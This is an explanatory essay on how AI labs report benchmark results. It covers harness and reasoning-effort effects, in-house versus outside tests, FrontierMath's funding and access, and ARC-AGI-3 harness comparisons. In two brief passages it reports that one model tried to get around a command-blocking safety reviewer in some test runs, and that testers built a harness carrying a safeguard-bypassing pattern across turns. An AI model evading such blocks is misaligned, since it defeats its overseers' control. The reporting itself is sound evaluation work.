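# How AI labs should report and compare benchmark results

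## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI labs run each new model on several benchmarks and publish the results as percentages, usually in a table next to their rivals' results. A score of 80% on a coding benchmark means that the model solved four-fifths of a specific list of programming problems while running inside particular software and under particular limits. The software, the limits and the list all affect the score, and labs choose them differently, but readers mostly remember the model's name and the percentage.

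Several kinds of reader act on benchmark scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and engineers who build models into other products. Inside the labs, researchers use scores to choose between training runs. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on training language models, Lambert tells students that every training decision rests on benchmark numbers, down to which version of a model ships. Safety teams use scores too. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a coding benchmark as one of several tests for whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous action under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Buyers lose money when a score is inflated, but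 safety teams also have to worry about scores that are too low, which can lead them to clear a model that can do more than the test showed.

Most people get a model's benchmark scores from a launch post, which the lab publishes on its own website on release day. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that these posts, more than peer-reviewed papers, now largely define the state of the art for researchers and the public. Speed is probably much of the reason. They counted 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, and a major AI conference takes five to six months from submission deadline to publication. At the 2025 pace, those developers would release about 60 more models in that time. The accepted ranking therefore forms before anyone outside the lab has had to check it. People still rely on it. In a 2024 essay, *Can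 You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan observed that they use launch numbers to decide which labs are ahead and often which model to use.

### How a run works

A testing program gives each task in the benchmark to the harness, which many engineers call a scaffold. The harness is the software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop). It sends the model text, and the model replies. On a simple test, that reply is the final answer. On a longer test, the harness carries out the action specified in the reply, such as running a command, then sends the model the result and waits for the next reply, repeating this until there is a final answer. A scorer applies the benchmark's rule to the final answer and typically awards 1 or 0. The benchmark score is the average across all tasks.

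GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark gets. It has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so each question is worth about half a percentage point and guessing earns about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark's makers kept only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The harness is little more than a template that wraps an instruction around the question and its options, and the scorer looks for a letter in the reply.

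Even so, one model can get two very different scores on it. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's public library of test code, gives 65.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which is 129 questions out of 198. OpenAI's own launch table, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*, gives 88.1%. The likeliest cause is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI ran the test at "high". The default is "none", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*, a documentation page for developers, and the sample command from Inspect Evals leaves the setting alone. That run also finished in about two minutes, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70, which is roughly what one would expect if GPT-5.1 was not thinking first. (The number of passes probably differs as well. Inspect Evals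 went through the questions once, but no whole number of right answers out of 198 comes to 88.1%, so OpenAI must have averaged several passes or used some other number of questions.)

SWE-bench Verified tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools along the way. Its 500 tasks come from real issues, mostly bug reports, that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It does not see the tests that will grade its work. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already passed and should still pass, which catches damage elsewhere in the project. A task counts as solved only if both groups pass.

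Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one complete way of running the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of the labs, starts each task in an isolated environment with no network access and deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix. The harness supplies a prompt, a command line and two tools for editing files. The model takes an action, sees the output and a reminder of how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) it has left, and acts again. If it uses more than 2 million new tokens, or re-reads more than 20 million stored ones, it has to submit whatever it has. Epoch AI averages the results over 484 tasks, leaving out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines.

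In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits, then reran key models. Their scores rose significantly, though nobody had retrained the models.

The harness alone can change a score substantially. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) got 33% from DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tooling, whereas its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. They found that some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the available tools. In later tests by Epoch AI, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Stronger models are still affected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*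 puts it, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

SWE-bench Verified is a useful example because its workings are well documented, though it is no longer a good test of the leading models. OpenAI has stopped reporting it, arguing that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

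### What can differ between two scores

A configuration is everything that defines the tested system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as the exact system and conditions "beyond the model name". Eight components cover most of what matters.

| Component | What can differ between two runs |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Which saved version of the model's weights answered, and whose servers ran it |
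| Reasoning effort | How much the model thought before answering |
| Harness and prompt | The instructions, memory, retries and control loop around the model |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code, edit files or search the web |
| Task set | Which tasks went into the average |
| Number of attempts | One try per task or several, and what the tester did with the extra tries |
| Budget | The ceiling on tokens, time or money |
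| Scorer | The answer key, tests or grading model that decided what was correct |

A model's name does not always identify the checkpoint, because labs keep updating models under the same name. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the improved GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. The server can also affect results, especially for models with downloadable weights, which many companies host. Epoch AI found one host that did not receive the right reasoning-effort setting from the service relaying requests to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B therefore performed the same there at all three effort levels, and a tester who trusted the label would have published a "high" score for a model that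 was not running at high effort.

A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the system gets at each task and how many must succeed. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. An agent that has a 75% chance of solving each task, with independent attempts, has a pass@1 of 75% and a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If the tester instead requires all three attempts to succeed, the score is 0.75³, or about 42%. A lab could print any of these figures under the benchmark's name in a launch table, and each would be correct.

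Budgets affect scores less visibly. Lambert reports that time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 to 15 points. The scorer can only credit what its designers foresaw. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the intended one, but the scorer marked it as a failure.

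The components also interact, so checking them one at a time is risky. For example, models use more tokens at higher reasoning effort, so a token cap that had no effect at low effort may cut off a model's reasoning at high effort. gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be evaluated properly on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI had to drop several hosts whose limits were lower.

### When two scores are comparable

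Two scores support a ranking when only the component being compared differs between them, or when someone has shown that the other differences do not matter.

Under this definition, anyone who compares scores has to say what they are comparing. It could be the model alone or the model together with its harness, as a customer would buy it. Both are reasonable to rank, but they require different tests. SWE-bench has a full leaderboard for systems of any design and a separate "Bash Only" ranking intended for comparing the language models themselves.

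Guidance differs, at least in emphasis, on how strictly test conditions must match. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, requires the same scoring criteria and graders in every case. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a tester who wants to know what each model can do may have to adapt them. OpenAI asks for more in what it calls a controlled comparison, which keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same throughout and uses either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. The two positions are compatible if the tester states which kind of claim the result is meant to support.

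A claim that a mismatch does not matter needs evidence, and that evidence has limits. Almost everyone who runs GPQA Diamond words the prompt differently. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss at high effort with several prompts and temperatures (the setting for how random a model's output is) and got averages between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring, but a test with only 198 questions could easily miss a real effect of a few points. It is also reassuring that labs' own scores on this benchmark have lately matched independent runs, though earlier scores did not always match. Anthropic claimed 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs. None of this evidence justifies ignoring a mismatch in reasoning effort, which probably caused GPT-5.1's 23-point gap.

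### Lab A and Lab B

Two hypothetical labs test their models on a 500-task coding benchmark built like SWE-bench Verified. Lab A's new model scores 80.1%, and Lab B's model scores 77.0%. Lab A lists its own score above Lab B's in its launch post. It discloses in the small print that its model solved 382 of 477 tasks, that Lab B's solved 385 of 500, and that each lab used its own harness. People outside the labs have no other information about the results.

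Lab B's model solved more tasks than Lab A's, 385 against 382, but Lab A's score is about three points higher because Lab A left out 23 tasks and so divided by a smaller number. Lab A's model may still be better at programming, but the higher score doesn't show that it is.

The difference in scores could also come from the harnesses. If Lab A's harness adds five points more than Lab B's, which is well within what Epoch AI saw with real models, Lab A's model would score about 75% in Lab B's harness, behind Lab B's 77.0%. If Lab B's harness has the advantage instead, Lab A's model is further ahead than the post claims. The small print doesn't indicate which is more likely. It also doesn't indicate how much reasoning each model did before answering, how many attempts it had, or what budget it worked under. Whether chance alone could produce a gap of 3.1 points is also still an open question.

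The figures show only that Lab A's system, as Lab A set it up, passed the tests on 382 of the 477 tasks that Lab A counted. They don't show that Lab A has the better model, or even that its model and harness together would beat Lab B's on the same 500 tasks. The result is useful to a customer who plans to use the model in that same harness, but less so to one who plans to use it in their own software. A safety team should not take 80.1% as the most the model can do. All of these readers would also benefit from knowing who wrote the tasks and who holds the answers, since that determines whether anyone but the lab could repeat the run.

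## Distinguishing in-house tests from outside ones

Labs often write "internal" beside a few of the benchmarks in a launch post and leave the others unmarked. Readers will probably assume the unmarked ones are independent, but sometimes they aren't. The lab may have paid for the tasks, kept a copy of the answers, or written new tasks under a published benchmark's name. Readers can identify these cases by asking who wrote the tasks, who paid for them, who can see them, and who ran the test.

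The writer of a benchmark decides what is worth testing and which answers are correct. Even an honest lab that writes its own test will tend to pick the kind of work it has been trying to improve at. Whoever pays for the benchmark may own the tasks or have a say in what the writers can disclose. Anyone who can see the tasks could train a model on them or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them, but only people who can see the tasks can find the mistakes in them. Whoever runs the test picks the harness, the reasoning effort and the budget, all of which can change the score.

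An in-house test is a benchmark that a lab writes, holds and uses to score its own model. An outside test is one that someone else writes and holds. Neither term specifies who ran the test. A score is self-reported if the model's developer ran the test, so a lab can self-report a score on an outside test.

### Some real combinations

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of questions that outside researchers wrote and anyone can download. OpenAI reported the score itself, but anyone with access to the model can ask it the same questions and compare the results. However, because the questions are public, any developer could also have trained on them, deliberately or not.

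The ARC-AGI-3 score in the same post has nearly the opposite strengths. ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, wrote the puzzles, keeps the scored ones private and ran the test itself, so OpenAI could not choose the tasks or publish the best of several runs. OpenAI still influenced the result in one way, because the run that scored 99.9% used its own harness.

A lab can also publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest private, as OpenAI did with GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. Outsiders can read the public tasks and get a fair idea of what the private ones are like, but they can't reproduce a score on the private ones. If the lab doesn't say which part a score comes from, outsiders may not know whether they can reproduce it.

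In-house tests with unpublished tasks differ most from outside tests. OpenAI's launch post includes several, such as "Internal Database Migration Tasks", on which Astra scored 63.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%. It helps that OpenAI also tested a rival's model, but outsiders still can't check whether the tasks are sensible or whether they suit the way OpenAI trains its models.

Some benchmarks are neither fully in-house nor fully outside tests. OpenAI wrote and published the medical benchmark HealthBench, so anyone can rerun it, but the scoring reflects OpenAI's view of a good answer. The right description can also depend on whose model is being tested. SWE-bench Verified is an outside test for Anthropic but partly in-house for OpenAI, which had developers screen the 500 tasks.

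### How many benchmarks come from the labs themselves

Baack and colleagues found that 36 of the 231 benchmarks highlighted in 2025 releases (about 16%) were created wholly or partly by a builder that scored its own model on them. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 that it had created.

These benchmarks also tend to be newer. Of the 36, 19 (52.8%) came out in 2025, compared with about 65 (28.1%) of the full 231. Builders therefore helped create roughly 29% of the benchmarks from 2025 and 10% of the older ones. Baack and colleagues read this as a growing trend, which is plausible, but data from a single year can't quite establish it, since labs may have stopped mentioning their older in-house tests by 2025.

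The count is a rough guide to how much of the evidence outsiders can't check. It treats a public benchmark with a few lab co-authors the same as one that a lab wrote alone and keeps secret. It also leaves out system cards, the documents in which labs describe a model's tests and safety findings. Labs report much of their in-house safety testing only there, so the true number of in-house tests is almost certainly higher.

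### FrontierMath, an outside test with an inside funder

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, which announced it in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored a little over 25%, when earlier models from OpenAI and Google had scored less than 2% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Because the problems were new and private, the result looked like good evidence of mathematical skill rather than memory.

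In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI had needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work.

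The news came out after a contractor complained online. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". OpenAI researchers denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI did train on the FrontierMath problems, but nobody outside the company could tell. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI had also run the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, an archived results page, notes that Epoch AI had no part in those runs. It suggests that OpenAI's results may have differed from Epoch AI's own because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems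 (180 instead of 290). A table that sorted benchmarks into internal and external would have listed FrontierMath as external because outsiders had written the problems, even though OpenAI had paid for them, could see the answers and had run the test.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Before a revision in June 2026, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In Tier 4, a harder expansion set, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions.

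Because Epoch AI knows which answers OpenAI has, it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on those problems.

| Test of GPT-5.4 Pro | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. There is no sign that access helped either model. But with so few withheld problems, the check could easily miss a modest advantage, and it can't settle what happened with o3.

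The worry is smaller still for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, which matches 40 correct answers on its 41 private problems. If Astra missed only one problem, it missed at most one of those OpenAI has never seen. OpenAI should still disclose its access, because the same table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%. Anthropic has never seen the problems, and the footnotes don't tell readers that OpenAI has seen some of them.

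Epoch AI set up its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, differently. It consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there is no answer key to see in advance. Each question comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI is the sole owner of the benchmark and sells access to these programs. In *FrontierMath*, the post that introduced the benchmark, Epoch AI committed to granting access uniformly and never exclusively, and disclosed a grant from Schmidt Sciences in the opening line. OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

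A lab may also pay an outside group to run a test. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed the payment, kept control over publication and reported a Tier 4 score of 2%, a low result that a sponsor would be unlikely to want. Anyone checking who paid for a benchmark should therefore ask about the run as well as the tasks.

### ARC Prize's three tiers of tasks

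ARC Prize Foundation also takes money from AI labs, but under its *Official Testing Policy*, sponsors get no privileged access to unpublished tasks and no influence over what the foundation tests or when it publishes. The foundation sorts its tasks into three tiers by who can see them.

Anyone can download the public tasks and use them for development. The foundation uses semi-private tasks to score the leading commercial models. Those models run on their developers' servers, so the foundation has to send the tasks to computers it doesn't control. The foundation requires each provider to agree to keep no data, but it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It uses the private tasks to decide its prize competition, and only a few trusted parties can access them.

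With two sets of tasks, the foundation can check for overfitting, where a system does well on particular tasks but less well on similar ones. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a system that has overfitted to them will score higher there than on the semi-private ones. The normal gap between the two scores depends on how hard each set is, so when the foundation checks an outside contributor's system, it accepts a new score only if the two results are within a certain range of each other, which varies by benchmark version.

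| Version | Difficulty of the public tasks | Largest gap accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Easier than the semi-private tasks | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Closely matched | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Harder than the semi-private tasks | 15 points |

A system that scored 85% on public tasks and 78% on semi-private ones would pass on ARC-AGI-1, where a seven-point gap is unremarkable, but fail on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are so alike that the same gap suggests overfitting.

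The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. When public scores start out higher, a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking, since scores on them are catching up with scores on tasks everyone has seen. On ARC-AGI-3, public scores start out lower, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap.

The method can miss a leak of both sets, because both scores rise and the gap may not change. A system could also overfit a fair amount and stay within the 15-point range, and the gap is of little use for a system that scores close to 100% on both sets. The check still takes little effort, and a lab could run it on an in-house test by publishing some of the tasks.

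### What in-house tests are good for

Public benchmarks become less reliable as they age. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On the published version, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have learned about these older vulnerabilities in training, so it built an in-house version using 20 serious vulnerabilities from the previous three months. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

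The new tasks let OpenAI measure further progress, which is impossible on a test where the score is already 100%. They also give a more realistic picture of what Astra can do with vulnerabilities it hasn't read about. These are good reasons for a lab to write its own test, and an in-house test isn't necessarily rigged.

It would also be a mistake to read the 61-point drop as the amount by which leaked knowledge had inflated the published score. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow the required attack at all, so 100% may be impossible. The tasks may be harder in other ways too. A limit of 300 turns also held Sol back, and it reached 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. (OpenAI switched between the two figures after launch.)

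The names of the two tests are likely to mislead readers. OpenAI's table lists one as "ExploitBench" and the other as "ExploitBench (June-Aug 2026)". The post's text calls the second test internal, but the table doesn't, even though it labels several other tests that way. A reader who saw only the table could reasonably think that ExploitBench's makers had released an update.

In-house tests can also cover a lab's own products. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an Auto-review feature that uses a second model to block commands it judges unsafe. OpenAI tested whether its models would try to get around a block, which few outsiders would have had a reason to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol tried to do so in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote the test after it had finished training Astra, so the tasks can't have been in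 Astra's training data. A lab can usefully disclose this timing in one sentence when it reports an in-house test.

### Where in-house tests fall short

If a lab leaves out the details of an in-house test, nobody else can supply them. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 4.2% and Sol 12.2% on an "Internal hallucination benchmark", where lower is better. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that the system card offers "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. The number of items matters because 4.2% could be 8 errors in 189 answers or 210 errors in 5,000, and a score from the smaller test would be much less reliable.

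It isn't clear what OpenAI counted as a hallucination. The system card describes a test of factual errors that uses conversations ChatGPT users had flagged as containing mistakes. The launch post, however, mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims a model makes about its own abilities. It also reports that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe what it could do. The table's figures, 12.2% and 4.2%, differ by a factor of 2.9, so they probably come from that kind of test. If so, a hospital couldn't use the 4.2% to judge how often Astra gets medical facts wrong, though the row's name suggests it could.

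Labs also tend to build in-house tests from their earlier models' failures. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it biases comparisons in favor of new models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of 10,000 conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If the lab makes a test from the 1,000 conversations on which the old model failed, the old model scores 0% on its recorded answers and the new one scores about 90%, although the two are equally good overall. Real cases are biased in the same direction but are less extreme, partly because labs usually run the old model again and it gets some of the answers right the second time.

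OpenAI discloses in the system card that some of its safety tests consist of cases that existing models handled badly. It also says that older models had low refusal rates on one set of adversarial prompts because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Readers should give less weight to an improvement over an old model on such a test than to the same improvement on tasks chosen without looking at either model's answers.

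### How to label a result

A lab should answer the four questions next to each score or in a note directly below the table. It should put "in-house" in the name of any test that it wrote and holds, and give that test its own name even if the format comes from a published benchmark. For an outside test, it should disclose any funding it gave and any access it has. Four of the results above would then look like this.

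| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPQA Diamond, 96.0% | Outside test with public tasks. Self-reported. |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, 99.9% | Outside test with semi-private tasks. AI labs are among the owner's donors. The owner ran it with OpenAI's harness. |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4, 38% | Outside test with private tasks. OpenAI funded it and can see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI ran it. |
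| GPT-6 Astra, "ExploitBench (June-Aug 2026)", 39.0% | In-house test of 20 recent vulnerabilities, in the style of ExploitBench. Self-reported. |

Readers can learn from a label how far they can check a score. The lab has to connect its in-house test to evidence outsiders can reach to give them something to check. Suppose Lab A's launch post lists the 80.1% on the public coding benchmark and also an in-house test of 300 requests from the lab's own engineers. On the in-house test, the lab's new model scores 71% and its previous model 58%.

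Lab A could release a sample of the tasks, say 60, and report the score on the sample separately. It should draw the sample at random. If the new model solved 54 of the 60 released tasks (90%) but only 159 of the other 240 (66%), the sample would be much easier than the rest and would make the test look easier to outsiders than it is.

Lab A could also run Lab B's model on all 300 tasks. If that model scored 70%, readers would learn that Lab A's new model beats its old one by 13 points but Lab B's by only one. Lab A would have to explain which harness it used and count refusals separately from wrong answers. OpenAI left two Claude models out of its in-house chemistry test because they refused most of the questions, which was better than publishing low scores that mostly reflected refusals.

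Better still, Lab A could give the tasks to an outside organisation and let it run both models. The tasks would stay secret, and Lab A would no longer control the settings or decide which run to publish. The organisation could also read the tasks and report whether they are reasonable.

The easiest step is to report the most similar public benchmark beside the in-house one, for the same models. Lab A already has the new model's public score, 80.1%, and would only need to add the old model's score on the same 477 tasks. If the old model had scored 79%, the new one would have gained 13 points on Lab A's own test and about one point on the public one. There might be a good reason for the difference, such as the public benchmark having become too easy or leaked into training data, but Lab A would have to give it.

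## Choosing a harness and prompt to fit the claim

A lab should decide what it wants to claim before it picks a harness. To show that a system can do a certain kind of work, the lab should test it in the harness where it does best. To show that one model beats another, the lab should run both under the same conditions, even if neither does its best under them.

OpenAI drew this distinction in its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, which also covers claims about safeguards (the filters and monitors around a model).

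| Claim | Harness it needs | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest one that a capable user would reasonably use | The harness, tools and budget, how the tester drew out the performance, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the capability |
| One system beats another | One shared harness, or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | All of those shared conditions, how many tokens each system used, and the known limitations |
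| A system's safeguards withstand attack | The one a credible attacker would build | The safeguards in place, the method of attack, the harness and the effort allowed |

A capability test can go wrong because the harness lacks something the model needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, when the harness used compaction. Compaction replaces the older parts of a long interaction with a summary. Testing without it would have underestimated GPT-5.5's ability to carry out attacks. OpenAI counts avoidable shortfalls like this as measurement failures.

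Tests of safeguards have the same problem, because attackers can write their own software. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute used Codex to build a harness that inserted a safeguard-bypassing pattern into their exchanges with GPT-5.5 and carried it from turn to turn. Testers who tried only simple prompts could have missed how well the attack worked.

OpenAI also accepts comparisons in which each system runs in its own optimised harness, provided the tester labels them as system-to-system comparisons. The choice of a shared harness for ranking models can be contentious. For coding tests, OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI, which is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but a rival might still object to a ranking that uses software OpenAI develops alongside its models. Epoch AI gives mini-SWE-agent as an example of a standard harness for comparing models, and warns that customising the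 harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", where the tester keeps adjusting the set-up until the score goes up.

### Keeping a shared set-up comparable over time

A shared harness needs maintenance, and any change to it can break comparisons with older results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, handled this well. It estimates how long a task each agent can complete with a given reliability, measuring a task's length by the time a person would take. It calls this the agent's time horizon. For estimates it reports together, METR uses the same tasks, scoring method, statistical fit and small set of harnesses. When it expanded its set of tasks and moved its tests from the Vivaria framework to Inspect, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up.

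To see why the second step matters, suppose an old model scored 60% in the old software and a new model scores 68% in the new software. If the new software is worth five points to either model, the new model is only three points better. The tester can find this out only by running the old model again. (METR changed its tasks and its software together, so re-scoring made the models comparable but couldn't separate the two effects. A tester who wants to separate them has to run the old tasks in the new software.)

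ARC Prize made a different choice in June 2026. In its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model plays small puzzle games, and the text of each reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can use it for notes. The original prompt mentioned this, but GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, which left them no notes to work from. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to make this explicit. It did not re-test the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its X thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

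The stakes were low at the time because the record score was 1.5%. But without new runs, nobody can tell how much of the later improvement in GPT and Gemini models came from the new wording. Re-testing one model from each family would have cost roughly $13,000 at the same average price and given at least a rough answer.

### What two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC-AGI-3 has since become the best-documented case of a harness changing a result. In each of its games, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, chooses an action, and sees the new grid. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

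The scoring rule makes the benchmark unusually sensitive to memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, bases a player's credit for a level on the square of the ratio between the human baseline number of actions and the player's own number. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point ARC Prize stops the run. Later levels carry more weight and combine what the player should have learned on earlier ones. A model that loses track of the rules takes more actions on every level and may never reach the levels that count most.

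GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private tasks in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply, and its own products keep that reasoning in the conversation. When OpenAI retained the reasoning between actions, Sol spent less time reasoning before each one and followed more coherent strategies.

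The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the harness could keep no more than 42 grids, and a game can include hundreds. Sol therefore lost the early observations it had learned the rules from. It also spent much of each game with a nearly full context window (the text a model can take in at once), which can slightly impair performance. OpenAI replaced the cut-off with compaction, which kept a summary of the early game.

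With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so the settings raised Sol's score from about a quarter of the human average to about four-fifths. The reported gain is for both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

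*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, from The Decoder, compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored shortly before. These results don't show which model is better at ARC-AGI-3, because Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games with the official harness, while Sol was tested on the public games with OpenAI's harness. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games were easier for it.

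### GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each model's developer built, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the score and cost on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

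| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

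The figures most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At matching effort levels, the harnesses differ by 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may well be due to chance.

As The Next Web noticed, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness. Even the most expensive Provider Adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run, probably because a model that has lost track of a game takes many more actions, and every action requires another request. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

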